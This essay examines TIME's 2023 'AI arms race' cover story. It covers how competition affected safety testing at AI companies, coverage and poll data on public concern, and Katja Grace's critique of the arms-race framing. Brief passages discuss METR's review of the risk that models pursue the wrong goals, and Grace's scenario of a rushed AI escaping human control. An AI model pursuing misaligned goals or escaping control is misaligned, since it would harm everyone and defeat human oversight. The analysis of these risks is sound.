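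OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told the AI industry newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and that talk of reduced testing wasn't "very fair". Automation could explain some of the reduction in testing time, but it is a weak answer to testers who said they lacked the time and resources to do the work properly, or to the complaint that OpenAI had run certain tests only on older, less capable models. The Financial Times report is the best evidence that competition reduced safety testing at OpenAI, though it relies on anonymous sources who may not have known why their leaders set the schedule.

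### Commitments and proposals since 2023

Companies' stated safety practices have expanded a great deal since the cover story. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for tracking and limiting catastrophic risks, in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety evaluations of their most advanced models, but they haven't always done so. Obsolete noted in April 2025 that Google still hadn't published a safety report for its leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

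OpenAI revised its framework that same month and dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to be better at dangerous tasks. The revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing the change. That clause makes one company's standard depend on another's, which is how a race to the bottom works in theory, but its existence does not show that OpenAI has used it.

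In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world might end up less safe. Because Anthropic itself cited its competitors' behavior as a reason, the causal link is much clearer than in the episodes from 2023. However, the commitment concerned future conduct, and dropping it doesn't show that Anthropic skipped a pause it would otherwise have made.

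Two months later Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software. The cover story had described this practice, restricted release, as collapsing. The decision shows that a company in a fierce race can still keep its strongest model from the public. It doesn't contradict the theory, since Askell and colleagues note that a company with a bigger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with added safeguards.

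In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review is evidence that safety practice at a leading company falls short of what more capable models will need, but it doesn't show that competition is the cause. Alignment is a hard scientific problem, and a company without rivals might not have solved it either.

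Hassabis, whose warning opens the cover story's discussion of danger, blames competition. In a June 2026 conversation at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), he said the companies were in a prisoners' dilemma, since taking longer to make something safer is harder than "just putting it out there". He would have preferred to build advanced AI slowly in a shared research center like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He has experienced this pressure first-hand but gave no example of Google cutting a test because of it. He also wants the leading laboratories to inform regulation, which could benefit Google.

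In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason for a joint rule, using an economic model of three competing laboratories. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule for all three.

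Those figures illustrate the argument but can't test it, because Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and adjusted the strength of competition until the laboratories in the model raced at that speed. The model also holds each laboratory's safety effort fixed, so it covers the pace of development and not cuts to testing. The model does help explain what is missing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Altman and Brockman's proposal would address speed directly. By making it, they acknowledged that they want their rivals bound too, but they did not acknowledge that OpenAI had ever lowered a standard to keep up with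 them.

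## Its part in public awareness, and the dispute over "arms race"

TIME commissioned the cover story because people were already paying attention to AI. Chow and Perrigo told newsletter subscribers that Felsenthal had wanted a piece on how and why AI had "exploded into the cultural consciousness". Any effect the story had on public awareness therefore added to the effects of ChatGPT and many other articles, some of which had made the same points first.

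### Earlier coverage

Fortune put Sam Altman on the cover of its February/March 2023 issue. On 25 January the magazine's editor, Alyson Shontell (2023), warned in *ChatGPT shows that the A.I. revolution has arrived. We're not ready* that nobody had solutions for chatbots' false answers or for their use by criminals and terrorists. Shontell suggested that big companies were holding back their stronger systems partly because they didn't want to repeat the mistakes of social media. Three weeks later, after Google and Microsoft had both announced chatbots, Chow and Perrigo's TIME cover story argued that big companies were repeating those mistakes.

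Roose's column of 3 February had "A.I. Arms Race" in its headline, 13 days before Perrigo posted the cover story. The column also included part of the cover story's argument, reporting that critics thought OpenAI's growing competitive spirit had compromised its original aims. Chow and Perrigo covered much more, including the Kenyan data workers, alignment research and corporate power, but others had already said that a race had begun and that it might be dangerous.

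Headlines had used the phrase "arms race" for AI years before TIME did. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of the rhetoric around AI, lists examples from Wired in August 2017, The Wall Street Journal in March 2018 and Bloomberg in November 2018. Those headlines were about countries. *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'* (Gordon, 2023), a Fortune newsletter of 17 January 2023, also used the phrase for countries, placing ChatGPT in a contest between the United States and China. Roose and then TIME used it for competition between companies.

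### Coverage and public opinion

The best measurements of the wave of coverage come from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles covered the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They then used a program to label the sentences about AI by the kinds of situation their words evoke, such as a warning or a risk.

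| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Average mentions of AI per article | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related labels as a share of all labels | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Hand-coded sentences with AI as the source of danger (two coders) | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly averages, which go from 132 articles to 842, give an increase of about 6.4 times. The averages are probably right, because six months at each rate makes 5,844 articles, almost exactly the size of the collection.

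Part of the rise in articles with danger-related language is to be expected, because articles mentioned AI more often after the launch and so had more chances to include a word like "risk". The share of danger-related labels avoids this problem, and it rose by about a quarter. The hand-coded figures show a bigger change, but they come from 400 sentences that Ryazanov and colleagues had picked because they already contained danger-related language. They show that when the news mentioned danger and AI together, AI had become much more likely to be the danger, but not that two thirds of all AI coverage was alarming.

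Much of the change came from sentences about particular abuses, such as fraud, and from vague references to threats from AI. Neither is the cover story's main subject. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to have shown that ChatGPT's launch caused the changes in language, let alone that any one article did. TIME is not among the 18 sites they studied.

Coverage on this scale probably made AI seem more important to the public. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes agenda-setting theory, which holds that news media influence what people think about more than what they conclude. It cites Swedish research in which issues that got more coverage in traditional news came to seem more important to the public over time. But this effect depends on the amount of coverage, and the cover story was one article in a period when 18 websites alone were publishing more than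 800 a month.

TIME's print readership was also small compared with ChatGPT's audience. TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring 'End of Humanity' Slammed as Fake News* gives the magazine's 2022 circulation as about 1.35 million. Even by Roose's lower figure, ChatGPT had over 20 times as many users by early February 2023. Circulation excludes people who read the cover story online, who may have outnumbered print readers, but many people had formed an opinion of ChatGPT by using it.

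Americans became more concerned about AI in 2023. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked them whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It reached 52% by August 2023 and was still 50% in 2025. The cover story appeared during the months when concern rose, but so did GPT-4, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and a statement in which the heads of the leading laboratories warned of extinction. Pew's figures can't separate the effects of these events.

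Concern was widespread in late 2026 too. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, included in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Most Americans now seem to be at least as concerned as excited, as Chow and Perrigo had told readers to be, but these polls don't show that the cover story influenced them.

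### Direct traces

Few people cited the cover story or said that it influenced them, so there is little evidence that it changed many minds. 80 Level reported on the cover as a curiosity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* came out four months later and discusses the corporate AI race at length. It quotes Nadella's remark about a race starting but cites Perrigo's separate report on Bing's threats. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed the pause letter, refers to an "AI arms race" between technology companies, but the phrase was so common by June 2023, when the study appeared, that its use is not evidence that anyone had read TIME. No official appears to have credited the cover story in public.

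Bruinsma and colleagues trace the media's interest in long-term dangers to the pause letter of March 2023. They name the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for shutting down AI development, as one of the most influential voices. In a footnote, they say his opinion piece appeared in The Times on 29 March, but TIME published it. The piece, which ran six weeks after the cover story, therefore seems to have influenced the debate more clearly than the cover story did.

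The cover story could have influenced public awareness without being cited, since people rarely remember where they picked up an idea, and a magazine cover can reach people who never read the article. But its influence is a guess, and it would be hard to show that 2023 would have gone differently without it.

### Katja Grace's objection

Grace, whose survey of researchers the cover story had used, rejected the arms race comparison in an essay TIME published at the end of May 2023. The essay doesn't mention the cover story. Grace was answering the argument, popular among AI developers, that if they don't sprint ahead, someone less responsible will.

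In that argument, AI is a classic arms race, in which a side that stops building weapons loses. Grace replies that this assumes somebody can win. If a rushed AI system escapes human control, the AI may win, and the company that built it would lose along with everyone else. Whether rushing makes sense also depends on how much a slower pace would improve safety, how bad it would be to come second, and how rivals would respond.

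Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, another person, Bob, might sprint anyway, and less carefully.

A small change to the earlier prisoners' dilemma shows how much this matters. The invented payoffs are still 6 each if both companies are careful, 3 each if both rush, and, if only one rushes, 8 for that company and 1 for its rival. But now each company that rushes has a probability q of causing a disaster that leaves both with 0.

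- If its rival is careful, a company expects 8(1 − q) from rushing and 6 from being careful. Care is better when q is above 1/4.
- If its rival rushes, a company expects 3(1 − q)² from rushing and 1 − q from being careful. Care is better only when q is above 2/3.

When q is between 1/4 and 2/3, each company does best by copying the other. Two companies that trust each other can then both be careful without anyone forcing them, which is impossible in the original dilemma. If the disaster is worse, so that each company loses 92 instead of ending up with nothing, being careful is better whatever the rival does once q is above about 2%. So even someone who thinks disaster is unlikely can doubt that rushing is in a company's own interest, provided that the disaster would be bad enough and that the company's own haste makes it more likely. A developer who believes that rivals will create the same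 danger anyway will not accept that its own haste adds to the risk.

The obvious defense of the phrase is that companies say they are racing and act as if they are. Nadella announced a race, Google declared a "code red", and OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT partly because it feared being second. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, calls this "a fair response" and answers it by distinguishing what people do from what it would benefit them to do. Chess champions might play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes were for checkers. They would be playing chess, but the event would not be a chess tournament.

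The title refers to a second analogy, in which cities rush to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Grace thinks the distinction matters in practice because people use the supposed need to win to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on agreements to slow down.

This objection barely weakens the cover story's argument, because the evidence from Google and OpenAI fits the basic meaning of "arms race" and Chow and Perrigo don't claim that racing is wise. The headline is easier to criticize, because many people will see the cover without reading the article, and in everyday use "arms race" implies that a country that stops will lose. ChatGPT's reply on the cover suggested the headline might be alarmist. Grace has nearly the opposite worry, that talk of an arms race can make recklessness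 sound necessary.

The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention* compares stories about AI "races" between companies or countries with "horse race" coverage of elections, which focuses on who is ahead. Scholars have found that such election coverage can increase distrust of politicians and news outlets. Race stories in technology news may not have the same effect, but an article about who is winning leaves less room to ask whether the companies or countries should be racing at all.

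### Companies and countries

Many readers had first met the phrase "arms race" in stories about the United States and China. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, compared 3,055 news texts from The Washington Post and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. The Washington Post appeared more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong paper presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. Xie and Jiang (2025), in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, studied 2,106 New York Times and Wall Street Journal reports on China's digital technology, published between 2016 and 2023. CSET found that more than 95% of articles about AI companies used none of the four rhetorical frames it was studying, and many were straightforward financial reporting.

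The term "arms race" is figurative when applied to Bing's chatbot, which was part of a competition for advertising revenue, but between countries the "arms" can be real weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes an AI program that beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights in 2020, and a swarm of AI-guided drones that Israel used in combat in May 2021.

The remedies differ too. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all operate under American law, so Congress could impose the same safety rules on all of them, and none would fall behind the others by obeying. No legislature governs both the United States and China, so they would need an agreement, and each would want a way to check that the other was keeping it.

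TIME used the phrase "arms race" to warn about haste, but talk of a race between countries can also weaken the case for regulating companies. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, industry and national security figures increasingly cite the race with China to resist antitrust, privacy and other rules for large American companies. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir, told Wall Street analysts in February 2025 that "we are at war with China" and in "an AI arms race", as Povolny (2025) reports in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*. By May 2026, according to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, China had become an all-purpose argument against slowing down.

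Grace's objection may still hold for a race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between countries could end with humanity losing control of AI, a danger it describes as less familiar to policymakers than the others. If that is right, even the government that comes first can lose. But governments have more reason than companies to fear coming second, because a rival's lead could threaten national security as well as profits.

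### TIME's later covers

In June 2023 TIME ran another AI cover, "The End of Humanity: How Real Is the Risk?", with the letters "A" and "I" glowing inside "humanity". In under four months the magazine's focus had moved from competition between companies to extinction, which the February story had treated as one danger among several. TheWrap reported an angry response on Twitter. One user mocked "tech doomers", another called the cover inaccurate and dangerous, and a third recalled TIME's cover on the Y2K computer bug. A few posts don't show what readers in general thought, but this cover was much easier to accuse of alarmism than February's.

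Later TIME covers focused more on the people building AI. Elon Musk appeared on one in October 2023 with the line "Elon Musk's Fight for the Future of AI". TIME named "The Architects of AI", a group that included Altman and Hassabis, its 2025 Person of the Year. The title recognizes influence on the year's news, for good or ill, so it was not an endorsement, but it went to competitors whose haste had worried TIME in 2023.

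AI has also become a larger part of TIME's business. In August 2026 the magazine published a cover story on OpenAI, based on what its editors called "unprecedented access", and its annual list of the most influential people in AI. Days later, TIME (2026) released a staff memo in which the editors announced new reporters, a plan to publish their AI newsletter five days a week, and a forum on AI leadership in Washington.

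A cover on the anti-AI movement followed in September, and critics again accused the magazine of alarmism. *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, alleged that TIME had hidden funding ties behind the story. The allegation is partisan and unconfirmed. TIME's licensing agreement with OpenAI also gives it a commercial interest on the other side.
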